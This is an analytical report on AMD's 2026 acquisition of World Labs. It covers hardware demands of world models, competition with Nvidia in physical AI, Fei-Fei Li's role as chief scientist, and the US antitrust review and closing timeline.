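World Labs' posts on Atlas don't give its size, so this comparison uses an invented network for both jobs. It has 20 billion parameters in 64 layers, and each layer represents a token as 5,120 numbers. An image takes up 4,000 tokens, and each number takes up one byte.

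The network does two main kinds of arithmetic. It multiplies every new token by the parameters, which takes about two operations per parameter. It also compares every new token with every token in the context, a process called attention. For *n* new tokens and *c* tokens of context, the total is roughly

operations = 2*Pn* + 4*ncdL*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *d* the numbers per token and *L* the number of layers.

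The table applies this to AMD's MI325X, which can do at most about 2,600 trillion operations a second and read 6 terabytes a second from its memory. The network uses KV caching, and the memory figures assume that each group of eight attention heads shares the stored results, a common way to save memory.

| | Language model, one token | World model, one step, 8 images in context | World model, one step, 100 images in context |
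|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated or denoised | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tokens in context | 10,000 | 32,000 | 400,000 |
| Operations | 0.05 trillion | 328 trillion | 2,260 trillion |
| Data read from memory | 21 GB | 23 GB | 53 GB |
| Minimum time for the arithmetic | 0.02 ms | 126 ms | 870 ms |
| Minimum time for reading memory | 3.5 ms | 3.8 ms | 8.8 ms |

The language model has to fetch all 20 billion parameters to produce one token, so it spends almost all its time reading memory while the arithmetic units sit mostly idle. The world model fetches the same parameters but uses each of them on 4,000 tokens, so arithmetic limits its speed. Faster memory would speed up the language model a lot but hardly help the world model.

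The world model takes much more computation to run as its context grows. With eight images in context, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do. With 100 images, it takes 13 times as much. Generating a picture in 20 denoising steps takes at least 2.5 seconds with eight images in context and 17 seconds with 100.

Long contexts also fill the chip's memory. The stored results for 100 images take up 33 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, with 80 gigabytes, has room for the parameters and one such context, while the MI325X has room for seven. A provider could therefore keep more users' scenes ready on each AMD chip, although the arithmetic would still limit how fast the chip could draw them.

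Frameboy, the live version of Atlas, runs at up to 15 frames a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds to produce each frame. The invented network would need about 500 milliseconds on one MI325X, even with only four denoising steps and eight images in context. At least eight chips would have to share the work on each frame, and probably more, because programs rarely reach a chip's maximum speed. The chips would also have to exchange results many times per frame, so the links between them would affect speed too. This fits with World Labs' statement that Frameboy needs a powerful GPU server.

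Amit Jain, who runs the video-model company Luma AI, described a similar gap at CES. He said a 10-second video is about 100,000 tokens, while a language model's reply is 200 to 300. By those figures, the video has as many tokens as 300 to 500 replies. Chatbots' replies can be much longer, especially when the model reasons at length, so the usual gap is probably smaller.

World models use a chip differently from a chatbot answering one person, but chipmakers already design for workloads like theirs. When a language model reads a long prompt, it processes thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic is the limit, as it is for world models. The same is true of training. Companies also serve many chatbot users together, so the chip produces many tokens each time it reads the parameters. With 100 users, the invented language model would need 2 milliseconds of arithmetic and 17 of reading per round,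 a smaller imbalance than with one user.

World Labs also chose an architecture that suits existing chips. In its post on Atlas, World Labs points out that transformers consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which modern hardware does well. So AMD doesn't need a new kind of processor for Atlas. World Labs' advice is more likely to change specifications such as memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips.

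A change in proportions can still be valuable. For example, attention requires many exponentials, which GPUs compute much more slowly than multiplications. Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials in its Blackwell Ultra chips in 2025. That September, it also announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU for very long contexts, and named video generation as one of its uses. Nvidia trains its own video and language models, so these examples are some evidence that a chipmaker benefits from having its own model researchers, and they also mean that AMD started late.

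### Measured gains on AMD's GPUs

Li said at CES that engineers from both companies had made a frame model run more than four times faster on AMD's chips within weeks. This is the best evidence that their joint work is useful, because the speedup lets a provider serve the same number of users with a quarter as many GPUs. But the gain came from software on a chip AMD was already selling, so it is only weak evidence that World Labs can improve the design of new chips.

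World Labs hasn't published a similar figure for Atlas. Its post on Frameboy mentions only "cloud GPUs", without naming the manufacturer.

Other developers' results are consistent with Li's. Higgsfield AI's *AMD x Higgsfield DoP x TensorWave* describes a test of the company's video model at 1080p resolution. Nvidia's H100 often ran out of memory, while AMD's MI300X, with 192 gigabytes, completed the work without changes. Higgsfield is an AMD partner and ran the test itself, but the result is plausible given the difference in memory. A comparison with Nvidia's newer chips, which have far more memory than the H100, would probably be closer.

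AMD's own engineers have also sped up 3D world generation. They took a program from outside World Labs that turns text or a picture into an explorable scene and cut its running time by 360 seconds on the MI250, an older Instinct GPU (AMD). Part of the saving came from loading the models less often. AMD therefore already had some of the skills that the purchase was supposed to bring.

### Physical AI and Nvidia's head start

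AMD and World Labs mention physical AI more than any other market. Li argues that language alone isn't enough to build AI models, and that without suitable hardware AI "remains trapped in the digital world" (Oreskovic).

Parv Sharma, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Singal that physical AI could become a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity. Developers need data center GPUs to simulate robots and train their control software, and each robot needs a smaller onboard computer. AMD sells chips for both, so it could earn revenue from developing robots and from the robots themselves.

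Nvidia has been preparing for the same market for years, and it already offers most of the software a robotics developer needs:

- **Cosmos**, which Nvidia introduced in January 2025, is a family of world models with downloadable weights. Some of them predict how a video will continue, and others turn the plain output of a simulator into realistic video.
- **Omniverse** is a set of tools for building detailed 3D simulations of places such as factories. Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, runs on top of it.
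- **GR00T** models control humanoid robots. They take camera images and instructions and return movements.
- **Nemotron** is Nvidia's family of open-weight language models, which companies can adapt and run on their own computers.

Nvidia has also partnered with companies such as Wayve, which builds world models for self-driving cars, and agreed in 2026 to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In World Labs' terms, Cosmos is mainly a renderer, Isaac Sim is a simulator and GR00T is a planner.

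The table compares this with what AMD had before the purchase and what World Labs added.

| Need | Nvidia | AMD before the purchase | What World Labs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating scenes and views | Cosmos | Micro-World, a research project | Marble and Atlas |
| Simulating robots | Omniverse and Isaac Sim | no comparable platform | SceniX's method for copying real tasks into simulation |
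| Controlling robots | GR00T | joint research projects | policies for individual tasks |
| Language models | Nemotron | small open models, and those of Silo AI | none |
| Computers inside robots | Jetson | embedded processors and Xilinx chips | none |

AMD was already working on world models and robotics. AMD's *Posts tagged GenAI* describes Micro-World 2, an AMD world model that generates video in real time as the user acts. The post calls Marble and Atlas a complementary approach because they focus on the structure of space. AMD's Silo AI team had also begun a robotics project with the Italian university UniMoRe and worked with Generative Bionics, a maker of humanoid robots (AMD).

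World Labs gave AMD a much stronger team for generating and reconstructing places than it had before, with products that people already use. It also brought SceniX's specialists in simulated objects, an area where AMD had nothing as good.

The main thing AMD still lacks is a general simulator. Developers who make a scene with Marble can load it into Isaac Sim to add a robot and physics, but Isaac Sim requires an Nvidia GPU. World Labs' success with robotics developers could therefore help sell Nvidia's chips. To keep more of those sales, AMD would have to build its own simulator or make a free one, such as Google DeepMind's MuJoCo, run well on its GPUs.

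Shrish Pant, an analyst at Gartner, was more enthusiastic than this comparison justifies. Pant told Singal that AMD can't win just by selling cheaper chips, because Nvidia won business customers with a whole ecosystem. In Pant's view, World Labs makes AMD a "full-stack player" offering everything from hardware to ready-made physical AI models. Pant is right that AMD needs more than cheaper chips, but it still lacks a general robot model and a widely used simulator. Sharma more modestly expected the purchase to help AMD narrow Nvidia's lead in software, including Omniverse, Cosmos, GR00T and Isaac.

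Before the World Labs deal, analysts at theCUBE Research warned that the strategy AMD used to beat Intel wouldn't work against Nvidia. They wrote in SiliconANGLE that AMD was trying to fit nearly two decades of ecosystem development into a few years, partly through acquisitions. The World Labs purchase fits that description well, since it gave AMD a team in two months that would have taken years to recruit. But an acquisition can't change the habits of developers who have long used Nvidia's tools.

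### What AMD means by an open ecosystem

AMD and World Labs also promised to strengthen an "open AI ecosystem". As part of that ecosystem, AMD publishes ROCm's code and supports UALink, a shared standard for connecting AI chips from different manufacturers. It developed the Helios rack with Meta through the Open Compute Project, whose members share hardware designs. World Labs also promised "widely accessible open models".

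Giving models away can help a chipmaker sell hardware. A company that sells access to a closed model chooses the chips that run it, but everyone who downloads an open model needs hardware to run it on. AMD can make sure that the model runs well on its GPUs from the first day. Nvidia already does this with Cosmos and Nemotron.

Atlas, World Labs' best model, doesn't yet fit that plan because the company hasn't released its weights. Su told Bloomberg there would be both open and proprietary models and that AMD would probably contribute more. That leaves AMD free to keep Atlas closed and publish smaller or older models. Nvidia, to which AMD presents itself as an open alternative, offers robotics developers a world model they can run on their own computers, so it is ahead of AMD on this point.

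### Whether AMD needed to own the laboratory

AMD could have continued its joint work with World Labs more cheaply as an investor and technical partner, but ownership has some advantages for co-design. Nvidia was also an investor in World Labs. Now that AMD owns the laboratory, it can show the researchers designs for chips several years away without worrying that a competitor will learn about them. The researchers can also shape their models to suit AMD's hardware, which an independent laboratory would hesitate to do because it might have to rent Nvidia's GPUs the following year.

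Meta is the best counterexample, because AMD is designing a GPU for Meta's workloads without owning any of Meta's research. According to Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*, Meta's first gigawatt will use this custom version of the MI450. But AMD has an obvious reason to design a chip for such a large customer. A laboratory of 70 people would have much less influence as a partner than it has inside the company, where its leader reports to Su.

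### What AMD already learned from its customers

AMD's large customers give it another source of information about new models. It has signed supply agreements with three of the leading AI developers, measured by the electrical power that the chips will use:

| Customer | Announced | Planned amount | First gigawatt | Joint engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | from the second half of 2026 | OpenAI advised on the MI450's design |
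| Meta | February 2026 | 6 gigawatts | from the second half of 2026 | custom GPU and the Helios rack |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | up to 2 gigawatts | from the first half of 2027 | tuning of hardware and software for Claude |

These agreements already involve co-design. AMD says its work with Meta covers silicon, systems and software. On an investor call about the agreement, AMD (2026) said it was testing the MI450 and Helios with the latest training and inference workloads. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Su at CES that OpenAI needs chips both for quick replies and for large volumes of work, and that these needs put different pressures on hardware makers.

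Futurum expects AMD to offer more customers the kind of tuning it did for Meta. This requires engineers who can study a customer's workload and decide which parts to build into the hardware. Futurum considers Taalas's founders well suited to this because they know AMD's designs. If so, AMD can adapt its chips to new models without World Labs.

However, the three customers have reasons to withhold some information from AMD. All of them also use other companies' chips, and OpenAI and Meta are developing their own. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said using varied hardware lets the company match each workload to the right chip (AMD). AMD may therefore see only the workloads a customer plans to run on AMD's chips, but it can ask World Labs' researchers about anything, including ideas that failed.

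OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also buy most of their chips for language models. AMD could have learned about video and world models from Luma. Jain said in January that Luma ran 60 percent of its fast-growing inference on AMD's chips and planned to expand the partnership about tenfold in 2026. By July, Luma was using thousands of MI325X GPUs to serve its text, image and video models, according to Luma (2026). Jain also told Su that Luma's next models would use autoregressive diffusion, the same basic method as Atlas.

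AMD already had a customer, Luma, with a similar workload at a much larger scale than World Labs' demonstrations, which considerably weakens the case for the purchase. World Labs can add a better view of research that is still years from becoming a product, which AMD needs for chips it will sell in 2029.

### Competition with AMD's own customers

Luma is also the customer with the most reason to object to the purchase. Luma and World Labs both generate video for filmmakers, and Luma says it wants to build models that simulate the physical world. Luma's engineers have worked closely with AMD's to make Luma's models run cheaply. They may now share less, because AMD owns a competitor that could benefit from what they reveal.

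Nvidia's experience suggests that customers will tolerate some competition from a supplier. Nvidia develops language and world models, and the largest laboratories still buy its GPUs. But few other suppliers can provide as much computing as those laboratories need. AMD is trying to win customers away from the market leader, and a customer who distrusts AMD can stay with Nvidia.

The risk with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic is smaller as long as World Labs concentrates on 3D scenes, but it would grow if AMD used the laboratory to build a large general model. AMD could reduce the conflict by publishing World Labs' models so that Luma and others could build on them. It would also have to keep customers' technical details from World Labs' researchers, even though their job is to advise the chip designers who see those details.

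### Whether World Labs is a good guide to demand

A chip designed too closely around one laboratory's models could work poorly for everyone else's. Researchers still disagree about which kind of world model will be most useful, and World Labs' own products need very different hardware. Frameboy occupies a GPU server during every visit, while Marble's finished scenes run on phones. If customers prefer scenes they can download, world models will need far fewer chips than Atlas's workload suggests.

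World models were also a small part of AMD's business in 2026, when its big orders came mainly from language model developers. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, written before the deal, expects AMD to take market share from Nvidia through 2030 but treats AMD's forecast for the overall market as a best case. If the market grows more slowly, AMD will have less room for specialized chips.

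AMD's engineers can check World Labs' advice by finding out whether Luma, Meta or OpenAI needs the same change. More memory and faster links would help with long contexts in language models as well as in Atlas, so AMD could add them at little risk even if world models remain a small market. A feature that only Atlas needs would be much riskier, and hard to justify for a model that changes every year.

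## Fei-Fei Li's move to AMD as chief scientist

Fei-Fei Li had led AI research for nearly 20 years when she joined AMD. Her field is computer vision, not chip design, but GPUs played a large part in the success of her best-known project, ImageNet.

### ImageNet, Google and Stanford

Li started ImageNet in 2007, when she was an assistant professor at Princeton. She thought programs were bad at recognizing objects mainly because researchers trained them on too few pictures. Her team collected pictures from the internet and paid tens of thousands of people, through a website for small online jobs, to check what each picture showed. The finished database had about 15 million labeled pictures in 22,000 categories.

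From 2010 the team held a yearly contest with part of the database, about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses about a new picture and failed if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet. It failed on 15.3 percent of the pictures, while the runner-up failed on 26.2 percent. Most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

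AlexNet had 60 million parameters, and its developers trained it for five or six days on two Nvidia graphics cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, so they had to split the network between the two. They wrote that memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size. Li attributes the breakthrough to the combination of ImageNet, AlexNet and GPUs, according to *Dr. Fei Fei Li on World Models*, a summary of a podcast interview.

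Li directed Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018. During a sabbatical in 2017 and 2018, she was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI and machine learning at Google Cloud (Ferriss, 2025, *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). Google Cloud rents computing and software to other companies, and Li's job was to turn research into products for them. That job, which lasted less than two years, is her closest previous experience to the AMD post.

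While Li was at Google, thousands of employees protested Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Li said in 2018 that weaponizing AI went against her principles. She now says that war has always used the latest tools, according to Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*. She is more likely to face the question of military use at AMD than she was at World Labs, because AMD's processors run El Capitan, an American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, and military contractors use chips from its Xilinx business.

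Back at Stanford, Li helped found the Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019. It studies AI's effects on society and advises policymakers. She left day-to-day university work in 2024 to start World Labs.

### Li's argument for selling

Li explained the sale in a September 28, 2026 essay, *To Seek a Newer World*. She starts from World Labs' founding belief that language isn't enough, because "the universe isn't made up of words" (Oreskovic). An AI that works with real things has to run on machines in the real world. She then writes, "Without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency. And scale." AMD and World Labs were already technical partners, and she calls combining them a natural fit.

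Efficiency is the weaker half of this argument. Hardware does affect it, especially in a robot, which has to run its models on a battery. But World Labs didn't need to be acquired to benefit from AMD's engineers, who had already helped make one of its models four times faster. AlexNet also ran on two cards that Nvidia made for video games, which shows that a model can succeed on chips designed for another purpose.

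Scale is a better reason. World Labs found that Atlas gained new abilities each time the company trained a larger version, so it had good reason to want many more GPUs. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the $1 billion that World Labs raised in February would pay for 50,000 of them for about 14 months, with nothing left for salaries. Google and Nvidia can afford far more than that every year.

AMD can supply GPUs at cost, which is a little under half the selling price at its average margin. But this saves money only if AMD has chips to spare. *李飞飞对话苏姿丰* (Qi, 2026) transcribes a November conversation with Li in which Su said that demand was far greater than supply. When supply is short, each GPU that AMD gives to World Labs is one it can't sell to a customer such as Meta, so the true cost is close to the full price. Li will have to compete with paying customers for chips, although she can now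 make her case directly to Su.

Li gave up much of her independence in return. As an independent company, World Labs could take money from both AMD and Nvidia and run its models on whichever chips suited them. It bought SceniX and released Atlas within a few weeks of each other. Inside AMD, Li will probably need approval for a purchase like SceniX, and AMD is unlikely to let her train a large model on Nvidia's GPUs even if they would work better.

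World Labs could also have raised more money. At a valuation of $8.2 billion, raising another $1 billion would have given new investors about 11 percent of the company. Investors might not have agreed to that valuation, because acquirers pay extra for full control. World Labs would also have needed to raise money again a year or two later. Technology shares fell sharply in November, which would have made fundraising harder, though Li couldn't have known that in September.

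Selling was therefore a reasonable choice if World Labs was short of computing power, as Li told Bloomberg. Her essay is also a founder's explanation of a sale that made her and her investors a lot of money, and wanting to secure that gain would have been reason enough to sell.

### What the post covers

As executive vice president and chief scientist, Li reports to Su (EconoTimes) and leads the World Labs team.

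Su described the rest of the job in November, shortly before the sale closed, when she and Li spoke at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. According to Qi's transcript, Su said an important part of Li's role would be to invest heavily in robotics research and build relationships with universities, start-ups and other laboratories. Su expects physical AI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to AMD over the next few years, but she doesn't think any company can develop robots alone.

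AMD already had what Su called a fairly large research team for physical AI and robotics, though its work was at an early stage. She didn't say whether that team would report to Li.

AMD has also said little about how Li's work relates to that of its other technical leaders. Mark Papermaster, chief technology officer since 2011, oversees much of the company's engineering. Vamsi Boppana runs the AI group, which is responsible for the Instinct GPUs and ROCm. The most natural division would be for Li to study what future models will need and recommend changes to AMD's chips, while Papermaster and Boppana decide what the company builds.

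These leaders may want different things. Papermaster argued in July that AI agents need many more CPUs as well as GPUs (Constantin, 2026, *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs*). Li's models mostly need GPUs with a lot of memory. AMD has a limited number of engineers and limited chip supply from its manufacturers, so making more of one product can mean making less of another. Su would presumably settle any dispute, so Li's direct access to her is valuable.

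It also helps that Li seems willing to look beyond World Labs' own approach. She told the conference that language and vision-language models would have a growing role in controlling robots and that recent results were stunning. She added that nobody knew whether researchers had found a fundamental solution, and that having to choose a direction made her somewhat nervous. Her uncertainty makes her less likely to push AMD to design a chip around one laboratory's models.

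### What Bill Dally did as Nvidia's chief scientist

Bill Dally, who became Nvidia's chief scientist in 2009, is the best example of what someone in this job can achieve. Like Li, he came from Stanford, where he chaired the computer science department. When he arrived, Nvidia's research group had about a dozen people, mostly working on ray tracing, a way to draw realistic images by following the paths of light. By 2025 the group had more than 400 people.

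Dally's most important contribution began at a breakfast with Andrew Ng, a Stanford colleague, in about 2011. Ng was working with Google on a neural network that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognize cats in internet videos. Dally thought GPUs could do the same work and asked Bryan Catanzaro, a researcher at Nvidia, to help Ng's group try. By Dally's account, they needed only 48 GPUs. Catanzaro's software grew into cuDNN, a library of fast kernels for neural networks that Nvidia released in 2014. Most AI developers came to depend on it, and it became one of the main reasons to choose Nvidia's chips.

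Dally's researchers also developed designs for the ray-tracing circuits that Nvidia put into its GPUs in 2018, and an early version of the switch that connects many GPUs at high speed.

A chief scientist can therefore have a large effect on a chipmaker without running its product divisions. Dally heard about an important workload early because he knew the people working on it, and he could assign a researcher to it before any customer asked. Li is well placed to do the same. Two researchers she trained, including Yuke Zhu, helped organize the Austin conference, according to Qi. Zhu and Jim Fan, another of her former doctoral students, set up the Nvidia group that developed the GR00T robot models. Li's connections can help AMD learn what robotics researchers need, but some of the best people she knows have worked for Nvidia, AMD's main competitor.

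The comparison is less encouraging in two respects. Dally is a computer architect who had spent decades designing processors and the networks between them, so he could judge whether an idea would work on a chip. Li will have to rely on AMD's engineers for that. Dally's successes also took years. Nvidia released cuDNN about three years after the breakfast with Ng, and cuDNN is software, which is usually faster to develop than hardware. If AMD's new research group takes as long, its first important results will arrive around the end of 2029.

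### Stanford and computing for universities

Li has combined work at Stanford with other work before. While she ran World Labs, she was on temporary leave from her professorship but still oversaw the Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. In October 2026, after the sale was announced, the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence* still listed her as Sequoia Professor of computer science at Stanford and called her a founding director of the institute. World Labs did not mention Stanford when it announced her new job.

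She was also still active in academic research. Li told the Austin conference that she had spent the previous two weeks reviewing results from the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in which simulated robots do household chores. The contest grew out of her Stanford laboratory, which built the contest's simulator on Nvidia's Omniverse. Li will most likely keep her Stanford titles and extend her leave, but neither she nor AMD has confirmed this.

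If Li stays at Stanford, she will represent both a company that sells AI chips and the researchers who can't afford them. In a June interview (Nuwer, 2026, *Fei-Fei Li*), she said that computing power, data and talent were rapidly becoming concentrated in private companies and that this wasn't sustainable. Her move to AMD adds slightly to that concentration. In Austin she called the failure to fund public research properly one of the biggest mistakes of this period in history. She argued that universities do the open-ended research that companies later build on, and that the public needs independent researchers to test whether AI models are safe.

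When the moderator, Peter Stone, asked what AMD could do about this, Su joked that he should ask AMD's chief scientist. She then said that setting aside some computing power for universities and long-term research was "absolutely" part of AMD's job (Qi).

Su didn't say how much. Even a small share would be useful. One percent of a gigawatt is 10 megawatts, enough for about 4,000 GPUs if each needs 2.5 kilowatts including cooling. But AMD's customers own most of the GPUs it is supplying, so AMD can't give that capacity away. It would have to donate chips or pay for time on a customer's machines. Outsiders can easily check whether universities receive the chips, so this promise will be an early test of Li's influence.

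### Who came with Li, and whether they will stay

Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, two of World Labs' three other founders, agreed to keep leading the team with Li. World Labs wrote that it would form a "frontier research organization" inside AMD. Johnson was a professor at the University of Michigan and a researcher at Meta before he helped found the company, according to *What Comes After ChatGPT?* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). Li's other duties will take much of her time, so Johnson and Mildenhall will probably run most of the daily research.

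World Labs didn't mention its fourth founder, Christoph Lassner, in the announcement. One founder reportedly announced in mid-2026 that they were leaving, and it was presumably Lassner, since the other three were still there in September. The reason isn't clear. Lassner may still have gained a lot from the sale. Start-up founders typically earn their shares over four years, so someone who left after two and a half would keep about 60 percent of them.

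AMD and World Labs haven't published any terms for retaining staff after the sale. AMD very likely made part of the payment depend on employees staying, or granted new shares that they lose if they resign, because it has few other ways to keep them. California, where World Labs is based, doesn't let employers ban staff from leaving for a competitor such as Nvidia.

Money is also a weaker incentive for people who already have a lot of it, and the sale probably made many of the early employees rich enough to stop working or start their own companies. They may care more about access to GPUs, freedom to publish and the chance to work with Li.

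AMD has a fairly good record of keeping the leaders of companies it buys. Boppana, from Xilinx, and Anush Elangovan, from Nod.ai, both rose to senior posts in its AI business. Xilinx's chief executive, Victor Peng, became AMD's president and retired in 2024, two and a half years after the sale. Li's departure would probably do the most damage, because she recruited the team and several members followed her from Stanford. She might return to the university after a year or two, as she did after joining Google Cloud, before any GPU that AMD started planning on her advice went on sale.

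## Regulatory review, completion and the first weeks

AMD and World Labs had to give US antitrust agencies a chance to review the sale before completing it. In its September announcement, World Labs said that closing depended on regulatory approvals and "other customary closing conditions", but it didn't name any regulator. The sale closed on November 13, 48 days after the reported signing, which was too soon for a long investigation to have taken place. AMD announced the closing on November 16.

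### How the US reviews a large merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and to wait before completing them. This is because a merger is much easier to stop than to undo once the companies have combined their staff and shared confidential information.

According to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*, companies in 2026 had to report any purchase worth more than $535.5 million unless an exemption applied. World Labs cost more than 15 times that amount. The filing fee for a deal of this size was $2.46 million, or about 0.03 percent of the price.

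The FTC describes the review as a series of steps:

1. The buyer and seller both file forms with data about their businesses and industry. This starts a waiting period, usually of 30 days.
2. The FTC and the Justice Department agree on which of them will handle the deal. That agency can then collect nonpublic information from the two companies and from others in the industry.
3. The agency ends the waiting period early, lets it run out, or sends both companies a "second request" for documents and data. In the first two cases they can close.
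4. Companies that receive a second request must substantially comply with it and then usually wait another 30 days. They can agree to give the agency longer.
5. The agency drops the investigation, negotiates conditions that protect competition, or asks a federal court to block the deal.

Companies reported 1,944 deals in fiscal year 2025, by the adjusted count in American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). In most years the agencies send second requests for roughly 2 to 4 percent of reported deals, though more often for very large ones. Complying with one typically takes months.

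A buyer can also give the agency more time by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again within two business days, which restarts the 30-day waiting period. Lawyers call this "pull and refile" (Milbank).

AMD and World Labs probably had less paperwork to file than they would have a year earlier. The FTC had introduced a much longer merger notification form in 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down on February 12, 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, so companies could return to the old form (Dvorak Law Group).

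The companies may also have had to send copies of their HSR filing to state officials and the Defense Department. Washington, Colorado and California have passed laws that give state officials access to HSR filings, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The Defense Department expects a copy when a deal involves applied AI or a company that does defense work (Hogan Lovells). Neither requirement lengthens the federal waiting period.

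AMD's shareholders didn't have to vote on the purchase. Nasdaq, where AMD is listed, generally requires a vote when a company pays for an acquisition with new shares equal to 20 percent or more of its existing shares, and AMD issued less than 1 percent.

### What the timetable suggests

The filing date isn't public, but merger agreements often give the companies ten business days to file and about three business days to close once the last condition is met. The table shows what those terms would have meant for World Labs.

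| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after signing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26 | signing | 0 | reported |
| September 28 | announcement | 2 | known |
| October 9 | HSR filing | 13 | estimate |
| November 9 | end of the waiting period | 44 | estimate |
| November 13 | closing | 48 | known |
| November 16 | announcement of the closing | 51 | known |

The thirtieth day after October 9 was a Sunday, so the wait would have ended on Monday, November 9. The third business day after that, excluding Veterans Day, was November 13, the day the deal closed. The match could be a coincidence, but an ordinary 30-day review explains the closing date well. The companies would have had to file by October 13 to complete the full wait before closing.

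A second request almost certainly didn't delay the sale. Even if AMD and World Labs had filed on the day they signed, the two 30-day waiting periods would have taken 60 days, not counting the time needed to gather documents. Withdrawing and refiling at the end of the first period would also have taken at least 60 days. An agency could have sent a second request and quickly dropped it, but that would be unusual.

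Early termination is harder to rule out. The agencies grant it for deals they don't intend to challenge during the waiting period, as they did in February 2026 for the chipmaker Marvell's purchase of XConn (FTC, 2026). If AMD and World Labs had received it soon after filing, they could probably have closed in October, so they more likely waited for most or all of the 30 days.

All of this is inferred from the dates. According to the FTC's *Reporter Resources*, US law keeps the review confidential, and the agency announces only one outcome, early termination. If the waiting period expired, there would be no public notice.

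The agencies can still challenge a completed merger, so the end of the waiting period isn't a formal approval. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the purchase in 2020, and lost in court in 2025.

AMD has waited much longer to complete other acquisitions. It announced the Xilinx deal in October 2020 and completed it in February 2022, after China's competition regulator approved it with conditions. The ZT Systems deal took about seven months. Even the Taalas deal, which cost about a third as much as World Labs, took roughly three months from its announcement in August 2026, possibly because Taalas designs AI chips, as AMD does, so regulators had more overlap to consider.

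### Reviews outside the United States

AMD and World Labs haven't said whether any authority outside the US reviewed the sale. Most countries' merger rules depend on how much both companies sell there, and World Labs probably sold too little to require a review. In the European Union, for example, a merger normally needs the European Commission's approval only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales of more than €100 million and other conditions are met. World Labs' worldwide revenue was probably below €100 million. Germany can review purchases worth more than €400 million even when the target's sales are small, but only if the target has substantial operations in Germany.

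Regulators can review an acquisition even when the target has little revenue. When Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai in April 2024, the deal fell below the EU's usual thresholds for merger review. Italy referred it to the European Commission anyway, and Nvidia couldn't complete the purchase until December, after the Commission had approved it without conditions.

A similar review of World Labs could hardly have been finished in 48 days. The Commission's first phase alone takes 25 working days, and companies usually spend weeks or months discussing a draft filing with its staff before submitting it. So there was probably no full review outside the US.

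### Questions a reviewer could have asked

An FTC guide describes three kinds of mergers that can cause harm. Horizontal mergers combine competitors, and vertical mergers combine companies at different stages of production, such as a supplier and its customer. The third kind removes a company that might have become a competitor.

AMD and World Labs competed very little. World Labs doesn't make chips, and AMD's own world model, Micro-World, is a research project. AMD might eventually have turned it into a product that competed with Marble or Atlas, but Google, Nvidia and Luma would still have been developing rival models. It would have been hard to argue that the purchase left customers with too few choices.

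The vertical questions are more serious because AMD sells chips to Luma, which competes with World Labs. AMD could supply World Labs first when GPUs are scarce, or use what its engineers learn about Luma's plans. But Luma can buy from Nvidia instead, so AMD has little power to shut it out of the market.

AMD could also try to keep World Labs' models off Nvidia's hardware. This hardly matters for Atlas at present, because customers use it through World Labs' cloud service and don't choose the chips. It would matter more if World Labs released downloadable models, which AMD could tune only for its own GPUs. AMD could also stop Marble from exporting scenes in the formats that Nvidia's robot simulator accepts.

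AMD would probably lose by keeping World Labs' models off Nvidia's chips. Most AI developers use those chips, so the models would have few users, and robotics companies could switch to Nvidia's free Cosmos models. Developers could also adapt a downloaded model to run on Nvidia's chips themselves if its license allowed it.

The companies didn't promise to support Nvidia's chips. Their promise of open models doesn't cover hardware, so it is weaker than the promise Nvidia made about Slurm when it bought SchedMD.

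No chipmaker depends on World Labs the way many of Nvidia's competitors depended on Arm. They built their chips from Arm's designs and couldn't easily replace them, which created a serious vertical problem when Nvidia tried to buy Arm. The FTC sued to block that purchase in 2021, and the deal was never completed.

Before the sale, AMD and Nvidia, the two main competitors in AI GPUs, both owned part of World Labs. The sale ended this shared ownership, which could have given each company information about the other's plans.

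Nvidia may also have needed its own HSR filing for the AMD shares it presumably received. A target's investors who receive the buyer's shares may have to file if their individual holding exceeds the $133.9 million threshold. If Nvidia invested between $80 million and $100 million in World Labs in February, its AMD shares would have been worth close to that amount. Investors with no more than 10 percent of a company are exempt if they hold the shares purely as an investment, but the FTC has long taken the view that a competitor doesn't qualify. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much it invested, so it isn't clear whether its holding exceeded the threshold.

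None of these issues seems to have become a public dispute. EconoTimes and Evertiq reported the completed sale without mentioning any objection from a regulator, customer or competitor. Luma had the most obvious reason to complain, but it depends on AMD for scarce GPUs and might have preferred to raise any concerns privately.

### Completion and the first weeks

Until the closing, AMD and World Labs had to operate as separate companies. They could continue their technical partnership and plan how to combine, but AMD couldn't take control of World Labs' products or prices. Companies that break this rule face fines of more than $50,000 a day. World Labs opened Atlas to the public on November 12, the day before the closing, so the terms of that release aren't good evidence of how AMD will run the business.

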